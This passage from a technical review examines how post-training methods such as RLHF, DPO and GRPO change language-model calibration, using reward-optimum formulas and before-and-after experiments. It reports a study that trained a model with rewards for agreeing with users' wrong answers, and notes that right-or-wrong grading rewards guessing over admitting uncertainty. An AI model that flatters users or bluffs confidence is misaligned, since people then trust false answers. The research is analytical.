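The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only if π equals π*. So the optimum is π*, which makes each output's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the same proof. Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum in theory.

For two answers a and b, Z cancels:

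π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

The old odds are still there, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the rewards. A small β makes the factor large. (π_ref is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, so these are not quite the base model's odds.)

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old distribution as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reward were good evidence about which answer is true, the new probabilities would be better credences than the old ones. People's preferences are weaker evidence, because they also depend on tone and length. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often give confident answers higher rewards whether or not they are correct. Under Bayes' rule, a confident manner would then count as evidence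 that an answer is true.

### What a reward can do to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1

A base model might answer a question with A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. How much of this distribution can be recovered from the output after post-training depends on how the reward changed the probabilities.

| What post-training did | A | B | C | What recovers the base probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
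| Nothing | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | |
| Sharpened all logits by 2.5 | 0.842 | 0.149 | 0.010 | Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 |
| Gave A a bonus of 1 (in units of β) | 0.803 | 0.148 | 0.049 | Knowing the reward |
| Collapsed almost entirely onto A | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | Nothing usable in the output |

Uniform sharpening multiplies all the logits by the same factor, as in the earlier example of tripled logits. If the factor is 2.5, dividing the new logits by 2.5 undoes the sharpening exactly on every question. The KL formula gives this factor if the reward for an answer is 1.5β times the logarithm of its old probability, meaning that people prefer answers the model already found more likely. A real reward would match this only roughly.

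A bonus for answer A also raises its probability to about 0.8, but it changes only A's odds against the other answers. It multiplies the odds of A against B by e, from 2 to 5.4, and leaves the odds of B against C at 3. Any temperature that lowers the first ratio also lowers the second, so a temperature of 1.97 returns A to 0.6 but gives B 0.25 and C 0.15, instead of their original 0.3 and 0.1. The temperature needed to restore A's probability also changes from question to question. If the base probabilities had been 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the same bonus would have raised A to 0.64, and returning it to 0.4 would take a temperature of about 4.5. If B had received the bonus in the original example, the probabilities would be 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07, and no temperature could make A the most likely answer again.

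In all of these cases, the starting model's probabilities can be recovered if the reward is known. Dividing A's 0.803 by e and rescaling the three probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A developer who kept the reward model could in principle do this, but someone who has only the finished assistant could not. Working out the reward from the starting model's probabilities wouldn't count as recovery, for the same reason that subtracting the whole post-training change from the weights doesn't.

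When the collapse is nearly total, the formula still holds in theory. With a bonus of 20, B's probability would be about one in a billion and C's about a third of that, so the ratio between them would still be 3. But recovering A's original 0.6 would require knowing the bonus very accurately. An estimate of 19 would give 0.80, and an estimate of 21 would give 0.36. Training also wouldn't keep the tiny probabilities accurate. The model learns from answers it samples, and it would almost never sample B or C, so an error that doubled B's probability would go uncorrected. If developers drop the KL penalty, the optimum gives B and C exactly zero, and the output is the same whether the base model gave A 0.6 or 0.99.

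### Preference collapse

When people disagree about which of two answers is better, a model could give each answer in proportion to its support. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that standard preference training doesn't aim for this. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, and the reward model captures this split accurately, maximising the reward without a penalty makes the model give the first answer every time.

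With the KL penalty, the model's preference between two answers becomes the normalised product of two numbers, the starting model's preference and the reward model's:

p_new(a) = p_ref(a) p_reward(a) / (p_ref(a) p_reward(a) + p_ref(b) p_reward(b))

Here p_reward uses the reward divided by β. If the starting model favours a by 90 to 10, raters are split 51 to 49 and β is 1, the trained model favours a by 90.4 to 9.6. It matches the raters only if β is 1 and the starting model was indifferent between the answers. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the model almost ignores the minority. This happens under the KL penalty when the starting model already gives one answer nearly all the probability. Neither a perfect reward model nor replacing the KL divergence with another measure of the same general type removes the problem.

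A small β adds to the effect. With β = 0.1, one of the values Xiao and colleagues tried, a 60 to 40 split among raters multiplies the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, so a model that started out indifferent ends up at 98 to 2.

What Xiao and colleagues call a bias is, for the question of survival, a good thing. The trained model fails to match the raters partly because the old probabilities are still in the formula. Their proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over many answers, and its optimum is

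π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

The optimum does not depend on the starting model's probabilities. In the practical version, the starting model still determines which texts count as plausible, because without that restriction one of the test models produced gibberish. If training reached this optimum, the output would reflect the raters' disagreements well but keep none of the starting model's credences among the plausible answers.

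Disagreement among raters is also different from uncertainty about facts. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) connects the two by arguing that a model which has learned to collapse onto one of two answers does the same on multiple-choice questions, putting nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right. The aligned models tested in the paper had ECEs of 14% to 20% before repair, which fits this account. But the formula does not imply that the collapse carries over, since it describes only the prompts and answers for which there is a reward, so the carry-over is a hypothesis about how the training generalises.

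### Rewards for correct answers

When a program checks the answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's probabilities for three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and are well calibrated, always giving the most likely answer, A, earns an average reward of 0.6, while sampling earns 0.46. As with the biased coin, the best guess wins. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective offsets this gain, so the optimum is to answer A with probability 1. This makes the model overconfident on questions where it still has only a best guess, but does no harm on questions it has learned to solve, because there it is both certain and right.

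Kalai and colleagues prove that any right-or-wrong grading also favors guessing over declining to answer. "I don't know" scores 0, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.9. A model trained to score well under this rule would have to distinguish a 0.95 chance of being right from a 0.85 chance, which right-or-wrong grading never requires.

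Reinforcement learning can preserve calibration if the reward is a proper score of the model's confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, using a proper score as the reward: the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A minimal model predicted simulated outcomes with known probabilities, and Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted the effects of perturbing genes. Two common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated predictions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 0.005 on the simulated data and 0.04 on the genes. A third, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), had an ECE of 0.24 on the simulated data and 0.29 on the genes. On the simulated data, it drove every prediction to the lowest or highest number available.

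The overconfidence came from how GRPO normalizes rewards. It samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Take an event with a true probability of 0.8 and a group of two predictions, 0.8 and 0.95. If the event happens, 0.95 scores better by 0.17, and if it doesn't, 0.95 scores worse by 1.39. Before the division, 0.8 has the higher average reward, because 0.8 × 0.17 is less than 0.2 × 1.39. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so 0.95 gets the higher average reward because it scores better 80% of the time. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, the ECE fell to 0.002 on the simulated data and 0.036 on the genes.

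Their models reported a probability as their answer. Most reinforcement learning rewards only the answer itself, and in that setting GRPO causes trouble even without the division. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, studied GRPO with neither the division nor the KL penalty. They measure a model's confidence in a response by s, the average log probability of the response's tokens, and compute how often a correct response has a higher s than a wrong response to the same question. This is the AUC, or AUROC, within a single question, and they average it over questions. Most calibration studies instead compare responses across questions.

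One GRPO update moves the weights in the direction that increases Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) sᵢ, where Rᵢ is the reward of response i and R̄ is the group's average. Up to a constant factor, this sum equals

Σ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ)

over all pairs of responses. Pairs with equal rewards drop out, which leaves the sum of s(correct) − s(wrong) over all mixed pairs. GRPO therefore increases the average gap in confidence between right and wrong responses, while the AUC depends only on how many pairs are in the right order.

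Say a model gives two correct responses scores of −0.1 and −0.5 and two wrong ones −0.3 and −2. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75, and the average gap is 0.85. There are several ways to widen the gap:

| Scores | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Average gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.1, −0.5 | −0.3, −2 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Every score doubled | −0.2, −1 | −0.6, −4 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
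| Doubtful correct response raised | −0.1, −0.2 | −0.3, −2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One wrong response raised, one lowered | −0.1, −0.5 | −0.05, −4 | 1.73 | 0.50 |

The last row has the largest gap and the worst AUC. The proof by Wang and colleagues uses the kind of change in the second row. Multiplying every score by larger and larger numbers increases the gap without limit but doesn't change the AUC. A training objective is "consistent" with the AUC if pushing the objective towards its best value always brings the AUC to its best value too, and the average gap is not consistent in this sense. The same argument applies to any algorithm that weights responses by reward alone.

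This shows that a GRPO-style improvement isn't guaranteed to raise the AUC. It doesn't show that the AUC has to fall, since the third row is such an improvement and raises it to 1. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO's method "inevitably misaligns" training with calibration, but their theorem supports the milder wording in the body of the paper, that improvement is "not theoretically guaranteed". The proof also assumes the scores can grow freely. In a language model, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, which limits how far the scores can be rescaled, and the responses the model samples change as its behaviour changes.

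Wang and colleagues trained two maths models, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 problems. Under GRPO, accuracy rose during training while the average AUC steadily declined. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller GRPO model finished with an AUC of 0.63 and the larger with 0.54, which is little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits the easy problems and sharpens the whole distribution, making the model more confident in both right and wrong responses.

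Their alternative, calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), replaces the average gap with the loss log(1 + exp(−t/τ)), where t is the gap for one pair and τ is a constant. This loss flattens out once a pair is clearly in the right order, so training concentrates on the pairs in the wrong order, and the loss is consistent with the AUC. CAPO also filters out correct responses that are very unlikely under the base model, which are probably lucky guesses, and wrong responses that are very likely under it, which may be nearly right. With CAPO, the AUCs on the same problems were 0.78 and 0.79, and accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. Adding only the filter to GRPO did not improve its AUC.

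Both methods started from the same models and reached similar accuracy, so GRPO's poor ranking was not necessary for better answers. But CAPO trains the ranking directly, so its high AUC may be newly learned rather than kept from the base model.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines models trained to solve problems and state their confidence at the same time. It finds that rewarding confidence directly can lower accuracy on hard questions, compared with training for accuracy alone, if the reward is badly designed. Some reward schemes that avoid most of this problem still tend to make models overconfident, and others tend to make them underconfident. In this kind of training, the developer's choice of reward shapes the stated confidence, whatever the base model's credence was.

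### What the formulas leave open

The KL formula describes an optimum that real training does not reach. Korbak and colleagues note that the ideal distribution may be one that no setting of the network's weights can produce. Developers also often stop training before the reward has had its full effect.

A bigger gap in the theory is that the formula doesn't determine how training changes the probabilities on new questions. On a training question, the checker gives the correct answer a bonus. On a new question there is no checker, so the model's behaviour depends on what it learned in general. It may have learned to raise the probability of whichever answer it already gave the highest probability, because that answer usually earned the reward. The effect on new questions would then be more like uniform sharpening than a bonus for the correct answer, and adjusting the temperature would undo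 much of it. Or it may have learned to raise the probability of answers with certain features, such as a familiar format, in which case adjusting the temperature would help much less.

None of the objectives refers to the activations. The reward depends on the text, and the KL penalty compares output probabilities. An assistant that still computes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in its middle layers can earn the same reward as one that computes only that A is the best answer, so no result about optimal outputs can distinguish the two.

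There is some reason to expect the middle layers to keep the base model's credences. If the conjecture about meanings is right, a calibrated base model already represents its confidence in an answer before it writes the first token, and post-training starts from that model's weights. The usual rewards don't favor erasing this information, but they do little to preserve it. To answer A every time, a model has to represent that A is more likely than B, but the reward is the same whether A leads by 0.3 or by 0.01. The size of the lead could persist because no update disturbs it, or it could fade as later updates reuse the same weights for something else.

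## Experiments comparing models before and after post-training

Researchers measure how much calibration a model loses in post-training by asking the base model and the assistant built from it the same questions, because the loss can't be determined from the training objectives alone.

### Six open models, with and without a chat template

An assistant normally receives its input in a chat template, which marks the parts of a conversation that come from the user and the parts that come from the assistant. Base models don't use one, so a simple comparison changes both the weights and the prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense separate these effects by testing on MMLU the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its template. They read confidence from the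 probabilities of the answer letters. Three of their six models show the range of results, with accuracy first and ECE second in each cell (4B means 4 billion parameters):

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0%, 0.06 | 78.6%, 0.08 | 79.3%, 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7%, 0.04 | 69.8%, 0.24 | 73.0%, 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5%, 0.06 | 57.0%, 0.38 | 58.1%, 0.42 |

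Across all six models, tuning raised the average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19, and the template raised it further to 0.22. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template. The average Brier score also got worse, although higher accuracy would normally improve it.

If the overconfidence were only part of the assistant's conversational manner, replacing the template with a plain prompt should restore most of the base model's calibration. Doing so eliminates about half of the increase in ECE in the two Llama models, but at most a quarter of it in the Qwen and Gemma models.

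The figures also give a rough idea of how much information the output still contains. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. With the template, average confidence is therefore about 0.79 + 0.11 = 0.90 for Llama 3.1 70B and about 0.58 + 0.42 = 1.00 for Gemma 3 4B. (This assumes that the ECE covers only the top answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it as covering all four options, but then a model that put all its probability on one option and was right 58% of the time would have an ECE of only 0.21.) Gemma gives nearly every answer it chooses a probability close to 1, as in the earlier example of almost total collapse, so any surviving differences are tiny. Llama's probabilities still vary, so a rescaling method has more information to use.

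The effect is unlikely to be specific to one developer's post-training method. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) plots calibration on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B and several post-trained versions of it. The base model is well calibrated, and the post-trained versions are significantly overconfident.

### Counting sampled answers

Letter probabilities can measure confidence only on multiple-choice questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested models on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion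 parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

The pattern changed when models reasoned at length before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples, so the models were underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-style problems. Post-training therefore doesn't always make models overconfident, at least when confidence is measured by agreement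 between samples.

With reasoning models, the result also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares measurements before, during and after reasoning. A model trained with reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before reasoning, but afterward its confidence was the most useful of those compared for picking out reliable answers. A single calibration score would not show this difference.

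Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their conjecture that a base model is calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to give, immediately after the question, the final answers the model would eventually reach. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on closely matched its real answer distribution, and was poorly calibrated where the add-on did not. The mismatches arose mostly because the model normally reasoned before answering. The test covered only base models. It would be less informative for an assistant, because an assistant that always gives the same answer is easy to predict even if it is badly calibrated.

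### Which stage does the damage

The same paper compares Mistral 7B, a version of it after supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned version after further training with DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory of proper losses would suggest this result, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't.

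In an older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that calibration worsened mainly during supervised fine-tuning, before RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on example answers from either Alpaca, written by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, written by volunteers. They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in text from Wikipedia, and answering MMLU questions. Calibration generally got worse with each of three passes over the data, and Alpaca did more harm than the same number of OpenAssistant answers. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers. Three passes of RLHF did not significantly increase ECE further.

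In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested two model lineages on MMLU at successive stages of post-training. The original LLaMA 7B became more confident during supervised fine-tuning and again during RLHF. Mistral 7B kept its confidence and calibration through supervised fine-tuning, but its confidence rose sharply with DPO. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that every post-training stage of Tülu 3 increased the number of errors it classed as confident. Supervised fine-tuning raised the count from 63 to 258, and DPO and RLVR raised it further.

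| Study | Lineage | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, Alpaca data | Calibration worse with each pass | No significant change |
| He and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, AlpacaFarm | Confidence up | Confidence up again |
| He and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Little change | Confidence up sharply |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Better calibrated than after DPO | Significantly miscalibrated |
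| *The Alignment Paradox* | Tülu 3 | Four times as many confident errors | More again |

The disagreement about supervised fine-tuning probably comes from the base models or the training data, since differences in measurement don't explain it. He et al. used the same measure for both lineages and found an effect in only one. The Mistral result was also the same whether researchers read letter probabilities or sampled whole answers.

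The choice of fine-tuning data clearly affects calibration. After one pass through OpenAssistant, LLaMA was better calibrated on MMLU than before fine-tuning, and its calibration worsened only with further passes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the problem with Alpaca is that its answers are too similar to one another, though they say this is mostly intuition. The fact that a model wrote Alpaca's answers can't be a sufficient explanation, because the UltraChat dialogues used to fine-tune Mistral also came from a language model. The harm from extra passes fits the theory, which gives a reason to expect it when the dataset is small.

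RLHF may have seemed harmless in Zhu and colleagues' study because they ran that stage with LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. In their fine-tuning experiments, LoRA did much less harm than full training, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 from one pass to the next. Another possible explanation is that their RLHF stage started from a model that was already overconfident, whereas Mistral's DPO stage started from a well-calibrated one. But He and colleagues' LLaMA model had also become more confident before RLHF, and its confidence kept rising. This makes LoRA the likelier explanation, although the two studies also used different preference data.

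Supervised fine-tuning left calibration nearly intact in one model lineage. Preference training after supervised fine-tuning made the model more confident or worse calibrated in every comparison except Zhu and colleagues'.

### Uncertainty about the answer and about its format

A model that answers a multiple-choice question is uncertain about two things: which option is right, and whether to begin its reply with a letter at all. He and colleagues write the probability of a reply as a product:

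P(reply) = P(reply | format) × P(format)

Suppose a base model has a 40% chance of starting its answer with an option letter, and gives B a probability of 0.7 when it does. The raw probability of "B" is then 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the model looks very unsure. He et al. found that base Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters put little probability on the letters and were underconfident when given a question with no worked examples. Five worked examples that answered with letters made the models more likely to answer with a letter and much better calibrated. Ending the prompt with an opening bracket, so that a letter was the natural next token, had a similar effect.

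This is a clear case of masking, since the credence is in the model and a different prompt reveals it. But the masked credence is the base model's, and post-training tends to remove this mask by teaching the model to answer directly. Once the format is settled, the assistants' remaining overconfidence must come from the probabilities of the options. In He and colleagues' tests, assistants were overconfident, and worked examples barely changed their calibration. They concluded that alignment "destroys" the base model's calibrated distribution and that examples cannot restore it. The evidence supports the point about examples, though other methods might still restore the distribution.

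A controlled experiment shows more directly what goes wrong. He and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on an easy artificial task, in which the model had to pick the option that corresponded to a given English word. They used LoRA and varied which part of the reply the training affected:

- **Format only:** supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of the opening bracket, or DPO preferred "(A)" to "It's (A)" with the same letter in both.
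- **Choice only:** supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of the right letter, or DPO preferred the right letter to a wrong one in the same format.
- **Mixed:** the training affected both at once.

They then measured calibration on MMLU, which they had not used in training. After format-only training, accuracy, confidence and ECE were all close to those of the base model given worked examples. Choice-only and mixed training made the model overconfident, and choice-only DPO had the largest effect. Format-only DPO raised accuracy on the artificial task from 70% to 96% without harming calibration on MMLU.

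The result bears on how training on some questions affects confidence on others, which the theory leaves open. Models trained on choices got essentially every artificial question right, so near-certainty was appropriate there. That certainty carried over to exam questions, on which they were often wrong. This resembles a general sharpening of the probabilities of the answer letters, which adjusting the temperature could partly undo.

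The sharpening varies by task, though. For each of seven tasks, He and colleagues looked for the temperature that brought Llama-2-Chat 70B's letter probabilities closest to those of its base model. The best temperature ranged from 1.25 on science questions to 3.62 on detecting toxic comments. If post-training had multiplied all the logits by one factor, the seven values would have been about the same.

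The account given by He and colleagues doesn't transfer easily to open-ended questions, where no single token marks the boundary between format and answer. For that reason, they call their training schemes a proof of concept.

### Rewording the question

An overconfident assistant can still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They call their measure calibration, but it is AUROC. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and sampled twelve answers per question at a temperature of 0.6, either all to one wording or spread over several paraphrases. They then converted the answers to vectors and treated a small spread among them as high confidence.

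| How the twelve answers were collected | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Two to each of six wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

With one wording, the chat model's AUROC is 0.08 to 0.10 below the base model's, so its answers carry less information about which of them are right. Rewording raises the chat model's AUROC enough to close about half of the gap, but barely raises the base model's.

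The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording of the question than the base model's did. When Cox and colleagues asked each Natural Questions item in two wordings, differences between the wordings accounted for 32% of the variation in the chat model's answers and 26% in the base model's. If wording made no difference, the figure would be about 17%.

This is some of the better evidence for partial masking. Rewording a question doesn't change the weights or give the model any correct answers, so the uncertainty it reveals must come from the chat model. Post-training seems to have narrowed the answers to any given wording, while some of the uncertainty still shows up as inconsistency between wordings. But Cox and colleagues did not compare the chat model's confidence with the base model's on each question, so the uncertainty they found could be new rather than left over from the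 base model.

Part of the original gap may come from the measure. A model that gives an answer a probability of 0.99 will produce it in all twelve samples 89% of the time, and at 0.999 it will do so 99% of the time. It is therefore hard to distinguish these two levels of confidence from twelve samples, even if the token probabilities rank them correctly. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 makes the problem worse. In separate tests on GPT-3.5, Cox and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature improved AUROC but reduced accuracy. The other half of the gap could therefore be a real loss of information, or an effect of estimating a sharpened distribution from a few samples.

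### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Training a model to agree could badly damage its calibration, because it rewards the model for endorsing falsehoods. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. The training prompts offered a wrong answer to a trivia question and asked the model whether it agreed. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for anything in between, with a bonus for words such as "definitely". Sahoo trained the model for 750 steps using GRPO with a KL penalty, and fine-tuned another copy on correct answers to the same questions for comparison.

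On 1,000 MMLU questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the untouched model, 0.099 for the one fine-tuned on correct answers and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. A difference at least as large as the 0.006 between the untouched and sycophantic models would arise by chance about 38% of the time, so the experiment did not find the collapse named in the paper's title. Before training, Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo thinks that a longer run or a stronger training signal would have had more effect.

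Sahoo then tried to recalibrate all three models with matrix scaling, a more flexible relative of temperature scaling. It multiplies the logarithms of the four letter probabilities by a 4 × 4 matrix and adds four constants. Sahoo fitted these 20 numbers on 200 questions and tested on the other 800. The sycophantic model's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042. After scaling, ECE was 0.037 for the model fine-tuned on correct answers and 0.060 for the untouched one. Sahoo interprets the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as a lasting effect of the sycophantic reward that scaling can't remove. However, the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates, whose 95% intervals before scaling were about 0.05 wide. The sycophantic model also had a lower ECE after scaling than the untouched one.

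Matrix scaling repaired the sycophantic model's calibration, but there was little damage to repair. The result also doesn't show that the old credences came back, because matrix scaling learns from 200 correct answers and can change which option gets the highest probability. The sycophantic model's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.3%. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a true base model. Sahoo describes the starting point as raw pretrained weights, but elsewhere treats Qwen3-8B as instruction-tuned. The experiment mainly suggests that short, penalised training on bad rewards adds little to whatever overconfidence a post-trained model already has.

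### What released models can't isolate

Most of these experiments compare models that developers have already released, and two releases usually differ in several ways at once. The Olmo 3 family has public weights for every stage. Its reasoning branch first goes through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* describes. It then goes through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The stages therefore differ in data and amount of training as well as in objective. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe answers rose and fell across these stages, and warns against attributing the differences to reasoning training alone.

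Other developers release less. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) notes that neither the data mixture nor the intermediate versions of Qwen 3's instruction-tuned models are public, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage raised Qwen3 4B's ECE from 0.04 to 0.24. Olmo's six RL-Zero models, which skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO, would better isolate reinforcement learning's effect on calibration, but the diversity study used them to examine how varied their answers were, not how well calibrated.

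Testing whether credences survive post-training requires comparing the two models answer by answer. These studies report calibration error, average confidence or AUROC over whole sets of questions, so they could not show this even with a perfectly matched pair of models. He et al. came closest to an answer-by-answer comparison when they fitted temperatures to the base model's distribution.

The strongest deployed systems have no public base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could test GPT-5.2 only as OpenAI released it, so they could study how it rates its own answers but not how post-training had affected its calibration. Their before-and-after comparison covers six models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and they caution that companies with different post-training recipes may get different results.

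## Rescaling the output probabilities

If post-training only multiplied a model's logits by a constant, dividing them by that constant would restore the old probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in 2022 on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its logits by the same temperature, T = 2.5, brought the calibration curves close to the diagonal on three separate tests.

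This is better evidence than an improved ECE alone. A calibration curve has several points, and dividing by one number can't move each of them separately. If answers with a rescaled confidence of 0.8 are right more often than answers with 0.4, the model's output must already have separated the two groups, because the division is the same for every question.

Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that "more intensive RL training might distort calibration in ways that cannot be remedied" by adjusting the temperature. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of post-training.

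### Fitting a temperature

The usual method needs n questions with known answers y. It chooses the T that minimises the average log loss,

L(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log softmax(zᵢ / T)[yᵢ]

where zᵢ are the logits for question i and the square brackets pick out the probability of the correct answer. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, this problem has a single best solution as long as the model gets at least one question wrong. (If it gets them all right, the best temperature is zero, which is a danger with small samples.) Take a model that gives its answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time. Its log odds are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and should be ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, so the best T is about 2.6.

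In terms of the original probabilities, the rescaled ones are

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Temperature scaling raises every probability to the same positive power, so the answers to any one question stay in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a model's top answer. The matrix scaling that Sahoo applied to the sycophantic model can change the top answer.

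This is also the method's main limitation. If post-training has reversed the order of two answers, no temperature can restore the original order. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares temperature scaling with fine-tuning on a task where models had to produce outputs that fit a target distribution. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, picked in hindsight, ten of twelve models fitted the target less well than their fine-tuned versions did.

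### Confidence across questions

AUROC compares confidence in answers to different questions, and a temperature can change that order when there are three or more options. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a toy example with four. Read in the direction that matters here, it goes as follows:

| | Top answer | Other answers | Top answer after dividing logits by 3.33 |
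|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.77 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Second question | 0.59 | 0.40, 0.004, 0.0004 | 0.45 |

Rescaling switches the model from being more confident on the first question to being more confident on the second. Flattening raises the probabilities of the three weak alternatives on the first question a lot, while the second question has only one serious alternative, which was already close to the top answer. If the base model's probabilities were 0.40 and 0.45, post-training reversed the order of the two questions and the temperature restored it. So rescaling can raise or lower AUROC, and a change isn't a fault in itself.

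In practice, temperature scaling usually has little effect on ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied classifiers that can decline to answer, using vision and language benchmarks. Temperature scaling improved their calibration but not their ranking. Only corrections that used richer features of the input improved the ranking. The effect can be larger at extreme temperatures. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 15 lowered the AUROC of some small classifiers, which were not language models, from 0.841 to 0.789.

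Temperature scaling is therefore a poor way to restore a ranking that post-training has damaged. Unfortunately, most studies that rescale language models' output probabilities report ECE, sometimes with the Brier score, and leave out AUROC.

### A temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that a single temperature works poorly for running text. Because only a small part of a response contains the actual answer, the best temperature for the whole response may leave the answer tokens overconfident. Their method adds a small network, the calibration head, which reads the model's last hidden state (the activations just before the logits) and predicts a separate temperature for each token.

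Xie and colleagues trained the head on GPT-4's answers to a varied set of instructions unrelated to the test questions. Where the model's top token matched GPT-4's answer, they used the ordinary log loss. Where it didn't, the loss pushed the model's probabilities towards a uniform distribution. The table gives ECE first and the Brier score second. The last column gives the Brier score the model would get if its confidence on every question equalled its overall accuracy, which can be calculated from the accuracies they report.

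| Model and test | Uncorrected | One temperature | One per token | Flat confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
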